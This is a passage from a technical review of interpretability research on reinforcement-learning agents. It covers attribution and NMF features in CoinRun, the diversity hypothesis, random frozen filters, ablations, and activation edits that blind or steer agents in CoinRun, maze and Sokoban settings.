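| Average gradient from zero to the actual activations | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Attribution | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The coin's effect levels off once *c* reaches 1, halfway along the path, so the gradient with respect to the coin is zero at the end point. Integrated gradients attribute 0.2 to the coin. The two integrated-gradients attributions add up to 0.1, the difference between 0.7 and 0.6. For any network, these attributions sum to *V*(*x*) − *F*(0).

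The total is fixed, but how it is divided depends partly on convention. Suppose the value rises only when a coin and a wall are both present, as in ReLU(*c* + *w* − 1) with *c* = *w* = 1. Raising both activations together gives each a credit of 0.5, while raising the coin first and the wall second gives all the credit to the wall. Starting from zero is also a choice, since a layer with no activity is an unusual state. The researchers considered zero a good baseline in practice because *F*(0) was similar in size to the average value.

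They found NMF even more useful on the attributions than on the activations, because it then favours features that affect the value function. Attributions can be negative, so they put the positive and negative parts into separate rows before factorising. With only four directions, the attributions gave features for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The first four directions from the activations had corresponded to two kinds of wall, the speed squares or left edge of the screen, and the left end of a platform.

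The researchers built an interface that colours each frame by these attributions and used it to examine some of the agent's failures, which occurred in about one level in 200. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late. The researchers chose the published examples by hand.

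### Concentrated attributions and unexpected signs

Attribution was concentrated in very few places. In one frame, ten of the 4,096 combinations of position and channel (1,024 positions times four channels) accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total absolute attribution. The researchers suggest that the visual shortcuts they suspect in this agent might explain the concentration. Their interface spreads each attribution over nearby positions so that a larger coloured area means a stronger effect, but this also makes the activity look more spread out than it is.

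Attribution was usually positive for coins and negative for enemies, as expected. But within the same frame, the buzzsaw channel had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at an adjacent position. The researchers' best guess is that this results from collinearity, where two features vary together so closely that training cannot separate their effects.

In their example, a coin and a long wall always appear at the end of the level, and the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 points for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

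| What is in view | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
| Wall only | +1 | −1 |

If only the first row occurs in training, the reward favours neither network. In the second network, the wall would receive negative attribution even though it indicates success. The sign of a single feature's attribution can therefore be a by-product of how the network divided the work among its features, so it doesn't necessarily show how the agent assesses the object.

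### Two frames that the agent misread

The CoinRun researchers also searched for frames where the value function was wrong. They used generalised advantage estimation, a standard measure of how much better an action turned out than the value function had predicted. It combines the one-step errors

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

over the following steps, with less weight on later ones. If the value jumps to 0.98 for one frame and returns to 0.95 in the next, with no reward, the error at the jump is 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98, or about −0.031. A steady value of 0.95 would give about −0.001, so a brief misjudgement stands out.

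This search found two cases in which the network responded to an object that was not there. In the first, the interface traced a brief rise in value to the coin feature, which had responded to the curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall. In the second, the value fell from 94 to 85 per cent when the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent, which was grey-blue in that level and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but most of the effect came from the agent. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

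These frames are more informative about the coin feature than another example of a coin would be, because they show that the feature can activate without a real coin. They suggest that a certain colour and curve, perhaps with a wall nearby, might be enough. Nothing in the list of strongest patches suggested this.

But attribution is least reliable on this kind of frame. In the buzzsaw case, most features had large positive and negative attributions at once, and a considerable part of the total attribution lay outside the NMF directions. The researchers had no good explanation, but suggested that one reason might be that NMF gives every frame equal weight, so a few unusual frames hardly influence the directions.

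### What the strongest examples leave out

The direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" shows how a list of top examples can mislead. The patches that activated it most strongly all contained a buzzsaw, but a commenter in a later online discussion pointed out that following it through whole games in the interface often shows it active on platforms without one.

Even a small weight can produce this pattern. Suppose a neuron adds 1.0 for a platform and 0.3 for a buzzsaw, and the recorded frames contain 1,000 patches with only a platform and 40 with both.

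| Patch | Activation | Number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and buzzsaw | 1.3 | 40 |
| Platform only | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Buzzsaw only | 0.3 | 40 |

The neuron responds mainly to platforms, but the 40 patches that activate it most strongly all contain a buzzsaw. A list of top examples would need more than 40 patches to include one without a buzzsaw.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from the inputs that activate it most. They set one channel at a time to zero in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and recorded how its accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. Then they ranked the photographs by the channel's activation and added up the absolute changes. If all photographs mattered equally, the top 10 per cent would account for 10 per cent of the total.

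| Photographs included | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers | Average over all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

Each of the top 15 photographs had almost nine times the effect of an average one, so they are worth looking at, but together they accounted for only about 0.25% of the channel's total effect. In later layers the effect was more concentrated in the top photographs, but most of it still came from photographs that a list of top examples would leave out.

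Images that activate a channel weakly can also show a different subject from those that activate it strongly. One channel in the last group of layers responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another responded to birds at every level, but the kind of bird varied. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for labelling neurons automatically, reports a similar drift. Its labels matched the top 0.1 per cent of images well, but the top 1 and 5 per cent often showed quite different things. Simple features such as colours stayed more consistent than complex ones. This may be partly because the image collection contained few examples of each complex concept, so images further down the ranking had to show something else.

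*Feature Visualization* (2017) points out that a dataset can supply examples from the whole range of activations, while optimisation usually gives one extreme. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a classifier whose known bias was missing from the strongest examples but visible in those from the middle of the range. For the submarine neuron, one could sort the recorded frames by activation and show a few from each tenth of the range. Frames that contain a submarine but barely activate the neuron would be particularly useful, because they would count against the label.

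### Objects that appear together

Sampling patches from a neuron's whole activation range does not show which object it responds to when two objects always occur together. Every CoinRun level ends with a coin and a wall, so patches at any activation strength could contain both. *Feature Visualization* warns that such correlations can make dataset examples misleading.

Other researchers later trained agents on ordinary CoinRun, where the coin is at the end of the level, and then tested them with the coin placed at random. These agents, and the one that the CoinRun researchers had published, mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end. In the altered levels, the value function generally gave the coin no positive attribution. Its estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the end. NMF on frames from these levels gave several directions with coins among their strongest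 patches, some together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, instead of the one clear coin direction found before.

This seriously challenges the simple reading of the original attributions, that the coin itself raised the value estimate, but it does not rule out a coin feature. The altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the speed squares, so the frames were unfamiliar in more than one way. The researchers also recomputed the NMF directions on the new frames, which could have left out a coin direction that still existed but now contributed less to the value.

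The contribution could have shrunk because layer 2b responds less to a coin in an unusual place, or because the later layers give the same response less weight. Measuring the original coin direction's activation on the altered levels would distinguish these explanations. If the activation stayed high, "coin" would still be a fair description of what the direction detects, and the mistake would be to assume that the agent was pursuing coins.

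## How training affects whether later features are interpretable

Because the coin and the end wall always appear together in ordinary CoinRun, an agent gains nothing by telling them apart and may never form a feature for the coin alone. More generally, what an agent must distinguish depends on what varies during training. The CoinRun researchers turned this idea into a hypothesis about when interpretable features form and tested it by training agents on different numbers of levels.

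### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers found interpretable features much more easily in layer 2b than in the other convolutional layers, and only when the agent had trained on many random levels. According to their diversity hypothesis, an agent will usually form interpretable features at a particular level of abstraction if the situations it meets in training are diverse enough at that level, and only if they are. Levels of abstraction range from small pixel patterns, to whole objects, to the rules that govern how objects behave.

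The "only if" part rests on generalisation, because the researchers expect people to understand a feature only if it is general, like a coin detector. A feature that recognises a particular hill in one level can predict reward just as well, as long as the agent keeps playing that level. Training on few levels therefore does not favour the coin detector.

The researchers do not expect the "if" part to hold strictly, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. If a game drew its clouds at random but the clouds never affected the reward, the agent would have no use for a cloud detector. They expect diversity to be enough in most practical cases, because a lack of diversity is usually what limits generalisation.

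The differences between CoinRun's layers suggested the hypothesis:

| Level of abstraction | What varies between CoinRun levels | What the researchers found in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Visual patterns | very little, since the game has only a handful of them | earlier layers: mostly memorised configurations of colours |
| Objects and their positions | the whole layout | layer 2b: coins, buzzsaws, enemies, ends of platforms |
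| How the game unfolds | very little, since a few simple rules govern it | later layers: mixtures of object combinations that are hard to decipher |

Receptive field size could also explain this pattern. Layer 1a's receptive fields may be too small to contain a recognisable object, while layer 2b's can show an object with a little of its surroundings. Layer 4a's are wider than the screen, so a person has to guess which of many objects matters. Layer 2b might therefore be the easiest to interpret no matter what the game varied. A game with simple layouts but varied rules would help separate the two explanations, because only the diversity hypothesis predicts that the interpretable features would move to later layers.

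### Training on 100 to 100,000 levels

To test the effect of fewer training levels, the researchers first trained an agent on a fixed set of 100. Its features were much harder to interpret and focused on irrelevant background objects. Its value function rose smoothly through each level, which suggested to the researchers that the agent had memorised how many steps remained. Receptive fields cannot explain these results, because the network's design stayed the same.

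Such memorisation can give accurate values. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999 per step, a guaranteed reward 200 steps away is worth 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. An agent that recognises a familiar background shape 200 steps before the coin can output 0.82 without detecting coins, enemies or buzzsaws.

The researchers then varied the number of training levels, using seven different numbers and training two agents for each. They built the same interface as before for every agent, with eight features from the hidden layer and their attributions to the value function. Two of the researchers, who weren't told the number of levels, independently rated whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its attribution made sense. For each number of levels, the table shows the average and range of the four ratings (two agents, two raters) and the average share of unseen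 levels that the agents completed.

| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating | Unseen levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4–53% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 6–23% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 10–21% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 24–45% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 54–90% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 75–90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 70–96% | 99% |

All 14 agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels, including the agents whose features were rated hard to interpret. Those agents did much worse on new levels.

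The raters sometimes disagreed widely. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other about 9 per cent. Without the higher rating, the average for 100 levels would fall from 20 to 9 per cent, so the apparent dip between 100 and 300 levels depends on that one rating. The main trend is more robust, because every rating for agents with 10,000 or more levels was higher than every rating for agents with 3,000 or fewer, though the closest two were 53.75 and 52.5 per cent.

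The percentages also aren't all multiples of 12.5, as they would be with eight yes-or-no answers. The raters must have given partial scores or judged each feature more than once. "Share of features judged interpretable" may therefore be closer to an average score than to a count.

The researchers list two further flaws. The raters could sometimes infer the number of levels, because a smooth value curve suggests memorisation. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which makes a chance pattern more likely to remain in the results. The researchers describe the results as primarily illustrative.

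The interpretability ratings partly measured whether an agent had overfitted, so some of their correlation with performance on unseen levels was built in. A feature lost marks if its effect on the value function made no sense, and the researchers gave the example of a background object that influenced the value. A feature that always responds to the same hill would score badly because hills should not matter, even though a person could easily say what it detects. Separate scores for whether a person can name what a feature responds to and whether that thing ought to matter would show how much of the correlation was built in.

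Generalisation also improved well before the ratings did. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the share of unseen levels completed rose from 63 to 74 per cent, but the ratings did not improve. At 3,000 levels, the agents completed 90 per cent of unseen levels, while the raters found only about a third of the features interpretable. The ratings then nearly doubled as completion rose to 97 per cent. If general features are the ones people find interpretable, it is odd that agents could generalise so well with so few of them. Perhaps agents can finish many levels with crude features and need to recognise objects properly only in the harder ones.

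Changing the number of levels changed both generalisation and interpretability, so the experiment cannot show that one leads to the other. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of levels fixed and improving generalisation another way, such as by penalising large weights. If the features then became easier to interpret, that would support the proposed mechanism. The CoinRun researchers call their hypothesis "highly unproven" and leave open how diversity, interpretability and generalisation are related.

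The researchers also note that the hypothesis may need refining, because retraining with random sprites and noise did not improve the synthesised inputs. They suggest that one may have to judge diversity by what the task requires. But then, if features stay unreadable, one can always say that the training was not diverse in the right way. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need a measure of diversity that they could apply before looking at the features.

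### The effect of network depth

Cutting the IMPALA network from twelve convolutional layers to five seemed to matter more for interpretability than the CoinRun researchers' other changes to it. In the smaller network, the features that identify objects were concentrated in layer 2b. In the larger one, they were spread over several layers and mixed with features that were harder to interpret.

So someone examining one layer of the deeper network would have found fewer object features, even if the whole network contained just as many. This complicates comparisons between agents of different depths. It also means that the success with layer 2b depends partly on a design choice that most agents do not share. The researchers did not publish ratings for the deeper network, so the size of the effect is unknown. Object features can still be easy to find in deep agents. For example, Mini and colleagues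 found channels that track the cheese in a maze-solving agent.

The researchers gave the smaller network more fully connected layers to leave more room for non-visual processing. If these layers combined information about different objects, the convolutional layers would have needed to do less of this. However, the researchers changed several things at once, and their remark about depth is an impression that they didn't test with a controlled comparison.

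*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) describes a more radical change, which removes the ReLUs that make later filters hard to read. A bilinear neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them. If both sums have the weights (1, −1), two pixels give

$$(x_1 - x_2)(x_1 - x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

This is large when the pixels differ strongly, whichever is brighter, and the contrast is visible directly in the weights. The ReLU network in the earlier two-pixel example needed two layers to detect such contrast, which was not visible in its second-layer weights, (1, 1).

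The bilinear agent matched an IMPALA agent, and occasionally beat it, on several games from Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. These games included Maze, Heist, Plunder and DodgeBall, all at the easy setting, so such a change need not make an agent play worse. But a later bilinear layer still takes channels as input instead of pixels, so its weights cannot be interpreted on their own. The proposed method first trains a linear probe, a weighted sum that predicts a chosen concept from a layer's activations. It then finds the channel combinations the probe relies on and traces them back through the preceding layer's weights.

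### Playing Pong with random filters

An agent can learn to play even when its convolutional filters are never trained. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the three convolutional layers of the Atari network random weights, froze them, and used PPO to train only the fully connected layers and the outputs. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

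Norton counted how many of the 64 neurons in the first fully connected layer had an average activation above 0.01. This layer takes the random filters' outputs as input, so the counts don't measure the filters themselves. In some runs, the game repeated the agent's previous move a quarter of the time, which prevents an agent from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves. Scores in Pong range from −21 to +21.

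| Filters and training | Agents | Active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no repeated moves | 5 | 3–8 | +16 to +20 |
| Frozen, repeats introduced gradually | 3 | 5, 7 and 11 | +14.1, +18.4 and +18.7 |
| Frozen, repeats throughout, first software package | 1 | 3 | +15.2 |
| Frozen, repeats throughout, second software package | 5 | 1–2 | −0.9 to −11.5 |
| Trained, no repeated moves | 5 | 58–64 | about +21 |

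Norton's headline figure of 1 to 3 active neurons for Pong without repeated moves does not match these detailed results. The good players trained without repeated moves had 3 to 8 active neurons. Agents with only one or two had trained with repeated moves, and they lost on average.

Norton also set neurons in this layer to zero. Without the active neurons, every Pong agent scored −21, while an agent that kept only its three active neurons scored +14.8 instead of +15.2. The drop to −21 is limited evidence, because removing every active neuron leaves the next layer with almost no input, whatever those neurons represent. Agents with trained filters also fell to −21. Removing one neuron at a time is more informative. In an agent with three active neurons, one hardly distinguished between moves, but its activity correlated with the value estimate. Removing that neuron lowered the score from +19.4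 to +7.4.

Random filters can support good play because they preserve much of what is on the screen. Norton trained a simple classifier to predict an expert's moves from the frozen filters' outputs, and it was right 91 per cent of the time using about a third of the 3,136 activations. The outputs therefore contained information that the fully connected layers could use, although the filters had not been trained to pick out balls or paddles.

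Training the filters still helped a lot. In Pong without repeated moves, agents with trained filters reached a score of zero within 5 million steps, while those with frozen filters took about 45 to 125 million. Many agents with frozen filters never reached zero. In the second software package, only about a quarter of the random filter sets allowed any learning. When Norton changed the starting weights of the output layers, a similar share of the sets worked, but they were entirely different sets. Success seems to depend on the particular combination of the filters and the rest of training, not just on the filters.

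Good play therefore does not show that an agent's convolutional filters have learned concepts such as "ball" or "enemy". The evolved agents also support this conclusion, since they could play well with irregular first-layer filters. These results do not rule out learned concepts in ordinary agents, because training may well produce useful object detectors when it can change the filters.

An activation movie is better evidence of a learned feature when it is compared with movies from an untrained copy of the agent, because random filters can also follow objects. For example, a 2×2 filter with the random weights 0.3, −0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 outputs 0 on a plain background with brightness 0, and 0.5 where a white ball with brightness 1 covers the whole patch. A movie of this channel would show a bright spot following the ball, even though the filter is untrained. The same effect could explain some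 of the submarine neuron's tracking, because much of the Seaquest screen is plain water. Comparing its channel with those of the untrained agent would show how much training added.

In *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davelouis, Martin and Bowling (2025) also tested fixed random weights. They trained agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with a single hidden layer that was not convolutional. With some arrangements of connections, agents performed better with random hidden weights than with learned ones. This result needs careful interpretation because MinAtar gives the agent separate input maps for different objects, such as the paddle, the ball and the bricks in Breakout, so the hidden layer does not have to identify them.

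Scoring is even easier in Freeway, where an agent that always moves the chicken up gets about 65 per cent of the best possible reward without looking at the traffic. One of Norton's agents scored 21.1 this way with no active neurons in either fully connected layer.

Norton tested only four Atari games, each of which shows much the same scene every time it is played. CoinRun would be a harder test, because the fully connected layers would have to recognise objects in layouts they had never seen. If random filters were enough there too, that would greatly weaken the argument that diverse levels force an agent's filters to become general.

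### Later evidence on the hypothesis

No later study appears to have repeated the central experiment, in which only the number of levels changes and people rate the hidden features. The CoinRun researchers published the weights of the agents trained on each number of levels, so new raters could judge the features without retraining the agents. These raters could be shown only patches of game frames, without the value curve, which could reveal the number of levels. The researchers also released agents for all 16 Procgen games.

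Some earlier results fit the hypothesis that diversity acts at its own level of abstraction, which implies that variety in colour and texture should mostly affect low-level filters. When Dai and colleagues randomised the colours and textures seen by their robot-arm agents, the structure of the filters changed mainly in the first of two convolutional layers. However, their measure captures regular structure, and people might still struggle to say what a highly structured filter means for the task.

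*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows that what an agent learns can depend on varying one specific detail in training, in this case the position of a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right of the level ignored a coin placed elsewhere, but an agent trained with coins scattered across the rightmost 20 per cent learned to collect them anywhere. The researchers studied only behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether the agent's coin features changed or only how it used them.

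This result also makes "diverse enough" harder to define. CoinRun varies its objects and their arrangement widely, but during training the coin was always at the end of the level, and that one regularity was enough to mislead the agent. Counting levels would not reveal the problem, since an agent could train on a million levels and never see the coin anywhere else.

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) found a problem for the "if" part of the hypothesis. Filan trained networks to predict the reward at each step of recorded CoinRun play (about a million steps from 9,925 attempts). A network with five convolutional layers had a mean squared error of 0.046 on unseen steps, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward.

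Despite this accuracy, Filan could not find the expected features. Linear probes did not accurately recover the distance between the player and the coin. The network predicted no reward for some edited frames in which the player reached the coin, but high reward for frames of random pixels. Input synthesis also failed to produce a sensible picture of a player touching a coin, but this is weak evidence because synthesis also failed on a CoinRun agent whose features people could interpret from game frames.

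Unlike agents, these networks only had to recognise the moment of reaching a coin, not plan a route or avoid distant enemies. The recordings covered at most 9,925 levels, one per attempt. Agents trained on 10,000 levels already had mostly readable features, so a lack of levels is unlikely to explain the result unless many attempts repeated the same levels. The result suggests that varied data and good predictions do not guarantee recognisable features, but it does not refute the hypothesis for agents.

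Evidence from image classifiers is also discouraging. In a large experiment with human participants, neither bigger networks nor bigger training sets made individual units easier to interpret. Classifiers may already have passed the point where more variety helps, as the CoinRun agents seem to have done by 30,000 levels. Bigger sets of photographs also aren't necessarily more diverse.

Other studies have used generated levels without varying their number. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) investigated whether agents group game situations by meaning. They chose Procgen over Atari because situations with the same meaning also tend to look alike in Atari's fixed scenes, so a network could group them by appearance alone.

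Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared five kinds of agent on just ten CoinRun levels. The attention maps of an agent rewarded for curiosity gradually came to focus on platform edges and collectible objects, while those of a DQN agent stayed diffuse. This does not establish that interpretable features can form with so little diversity in training, because an attention map shows which regions influence an output, not what any feature detects. An agent that had memorised the ten levels could also attend to platform edges.

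The closest thing to a further test is a Heist agent from a master's thesis, summarised in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. The agent's network had five convolutional layers, following the CoinRun design, and trained on an unlimited supply of levels. It did not learn to play successfully when trained on the usual few hundred levels, which ruled out comparing high and low diversity.

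To look for separate channels for the keys and the gem, the thesis recorded one route through a T-shaped maze four times, changing only the object at the end. Several first-layer channels responded selectively to a particular object, such as the blue key. In the last two convolutional layers, the same channels were active for all four objects, but at different strengths. The average activations rose and fell almost in parallel along the route, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two layers. The diversity hypothesis might lead one to expect separate channels for these objects in the middle or later layers.

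A person can still describe what such a channel does, but "blue-key detector" would be the wrong name. Most of these results come from one stage of one agent's training, so channels in other agents might have different roles. In every level of Heist, the player needs the blue key first, then the green, then the red. An agent that always pursues its targets in the same order may do well with one signal that all the targets share, marking the next thing to collect and varying in strength with how far the game has progressed.

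## Testing a feature's meaning by changing the network

A channel can respond to the same object in every frame and still have no effect on the agent's moves. Suppose two channels, *p* and *q*, both equal 1 when a buzzsaw is near and 0 otherwise, and the agent's score for jumping is

$$J = 2p + 0q$$

In recorded play, both channels predict jumping equally well, and their maximally activating patches would look the same. But setting *p* to zero lowers the jumping score near a buzzsaw from 2 to 0, while setting *q* to zero changes nothing. Researchers call this kind of deliberate change an intervention.

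Attribution would also distinguish *p* from *q*, but it only divides up one output for one frame. After an intervention, the agent can keep playing, and researchers can check whether it makes the mistakes they would expect from the channel's label. The evidence about the submarine neuron in Seaquest includes no such test, so the agent might steer just as well without that neuron.

### Switching off units

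The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets part of a network to zero. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen took the idea from neuroscience in *How Do You Act?* (2020). They knew of no earlier work that had used ablation to interpret reinforcement-learning agents, although Dai and colleagues had switched off filters in their robot-arm agents in 2019.

The agents had two fully connected layers, one of 400 units and one of 300, and no convolutional layers. One agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, another had to swing the pole up before balancing it, and a third swung up a pendulum without a cart. The researchers switched off blocks of neighbouring units, moving the block along the layer ten units at a time.

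Removing any block of 120 units from the first layer did not affect the balancing agent. For the two agents that had to swing something up, removing a block of that size usually harmed performance, but sometimes had little effect or even improved it. Removing 30 per cent of the units in the second layer badly harmed both agents with a cart, but in many cases made no difference to the pendulum agent. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart.

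That conclusion comes from comparing three separately trained networks, so chance differences between them could have contributed to it. Each block is also an arbitrary sample, because neighbouring units in a fully connected layer have no more in common than distant ones. The experiment shows where damage matters, but not what any unit responds to.

The harmless ablations are just as hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that the network may have had spare capacity, or that other units carried the same information. They suggest that some ablations helped because some units had been competing with one another.

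A small example shows how redundancy can hide a unit's role. Let *a* and *b* both equal 1 when a buzzsaw is near, and let a later unit compute

$$h = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

| Detectors switched off | *a* | *b* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two detectors do the same job, removing one at a time will suggest that neither matters. Removing both would show their effect, but a layer of 32 channels has 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three. Researchers therefore need some idea of which channels to test together before they start.

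### Blinding the CoinRun agent to a hazard

Researchers studying an agent trained on CoinRun had already labelled features in layer 2b by applying NMF to attributions, so they could predict that an agent without its buzzsaw feature would run into buzzsaws but otherwise play normally. They tested this prediction by editing the weights by hand.

Let *v* be the list of 32 channel weights that defines the feature. The edit uses the projection matrix

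$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^{2}}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of activations unchanged. Multiplying the activations *a* at one position by *P* gives

$$P a = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert v \rVert^{2}}\, v$$

so *P* subtracts the part of the activity that lies along *v* and keeps everything at right angles to it. With three channels and *v* = (1, 0, 0), for example, the activations (2, 3, 1) become (0, 3, 1).

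The researchers built this step into the next convolutional layer, 3a. Each position in that layer's 5×5 window has a 32×32 weight matrix *K* connecting the incoming channels to the outgoing ones. Replacing every *K* with *PK* stops activity along *v* from affecting the layer's output. Since the NMF directions were close to single channels, the edit nearly disconnected one channel from 3a.

They removed the buzzsaw feature from one copy of the agent and the feature for enemies moving left from another. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, broken down by what it ran into.

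| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent hit a buzzsaw in 1,276 levels instead of 37, and its other failures hardly changed. The enemy edit also removed a feature from layer 2b, but the agent then hit buzzsaws in only 36 levels, so general damage to the layer does not explain the increase to 1,276.

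The enemy edit was less specific. The agent collided with enemies moving left in 469 levels, up from 16, but it also collided with enemies moving right in 97 levels, up from 12. Enemies in CoinRun can turn around, so the agent may have failed to notice an enemy while it was moving left and then hit it after it turned. The feature might also respond weakly to enemies moving right. The counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

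When the original agent could not see the buzzsaws, it hit one in 32.20 per cent of levels (last row of the table). The edit therefore produced (12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37), or about 39 per cent, of the increase that comes from not seeing them at all. The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit, but could not raise this share above about 50 per cent without harming the agent's other abilities.

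The researchers concluded that the agent has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The CoinRun network has no connections that skip a layer, so the remaining information must also pass through layer 2b, in channels or combinations of channels that the edit did not change. One candidate is the direction they had labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". If some of the information shares channels with information about platforms, that would also explain why further edits damaged other skills. The result supports calling the feature one of the agent's buzzsaw detectors.

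The researchers report no such edit for the coin feature, whose role is more doubtful. Ordinary levels would be a poor test of that role, because an agent that simply runs to the end reaches the coin anyway.

### Redirecting an agent in a maze

The CoinRun edits made an agent worse at a chosen task, whereas Mini and colleagues tried to steer their maze-solving agent to a chosen place. During training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right, so the researchers studied the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the top right split.

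They first tested the 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese, all in one layer about halfway through the network. While running the network on one maze, they replaced these channels' activations with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however much the walls differ.

Over 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent's choice, largely through the cheese's position. The changes that occurred with the cheese in the same place suggest that the channels also carry some information about the rest of the maze.

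A broader measure gives a weaker result. For 30 mazes, the researchers calculated the average change in action probabilities over every free square, and repeated the test with 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position differed, as expected from their label. But most of the 1.26 per cent change also appeared when the cheese was in the same place. The researchers acknowledge that this difference is smaller than expected if the channels carried only the cheese's position. They point out that the average does not show whether the changes are small and widespread or concentrated at a few pivotal squares. A corridor usually has only one sensible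 way forward, so changes at the decision square are more informative about the agent's choice.

The researchers then edited one of the layer's 32,768 activations (128 channels of 16×16 positions) by hand. They chose a part of the maze and set the activation at the corresponding position in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had picked by trying different ones on one maze. The agent often went to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese, although some places did not attract it.

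To measure the effect, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest route to the target:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}$$

Here *t* is the number of moves, and π(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*) is the probability that the agent makes the right move at step *i*. The root keeps long routes from scoring low just because they have more steps. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when the researchers edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

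The difference applies to each step, so it compounds over a route. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole route about 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 2.6 per cent at 0.695 per move. An agent can still reach the target after a wrong turn, so these figures are not its chances of arriving.

The edits worked less well for targets far from the agent's usual route to the top right. Some targets were easy to reach because the agent would have headed that way anyway, so the researchers compared the edited agent with the original. They found that the edits raised the path probability at every distance.

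Putting real cheese at the target worked even better than the edit. The researchers infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find. Real cheese can influence all 128 channels, while the edit changes at most 11. The form of the signal might matter too. Real cheese produces a pattern of natural strengths across several positions and channels, and later layers may respond less to a single large value. Comparing the hand-made edit with a copy of all 11 complete channels from a maze with the cheese at the target would help separate these explanations.

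Another experiment used the difference between the network's activations at the start of a maze with cheese and at the start of the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to choose the route to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it did not make the agent more likely to go there, so reversing an edit that suppresses a behaviour does not necessarily strengthen that behaviour.

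### Channels that carry future moves

Buzzsaws and cheese are visible on the screen, but two studies of agents that play Sokoban found features that concern moves the agent has yet to make. In this puzzle, the player must push four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The agents have three convolutional layers with memory, each with 32 channels. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move. Each channel has one position for each square of the board, so researchers can look for information about a square at the matching position.

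*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes a search for two concepts. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. The value of each concept is one of the four directions or "never". The researchers could assign these values only after watching the agent finish the level.

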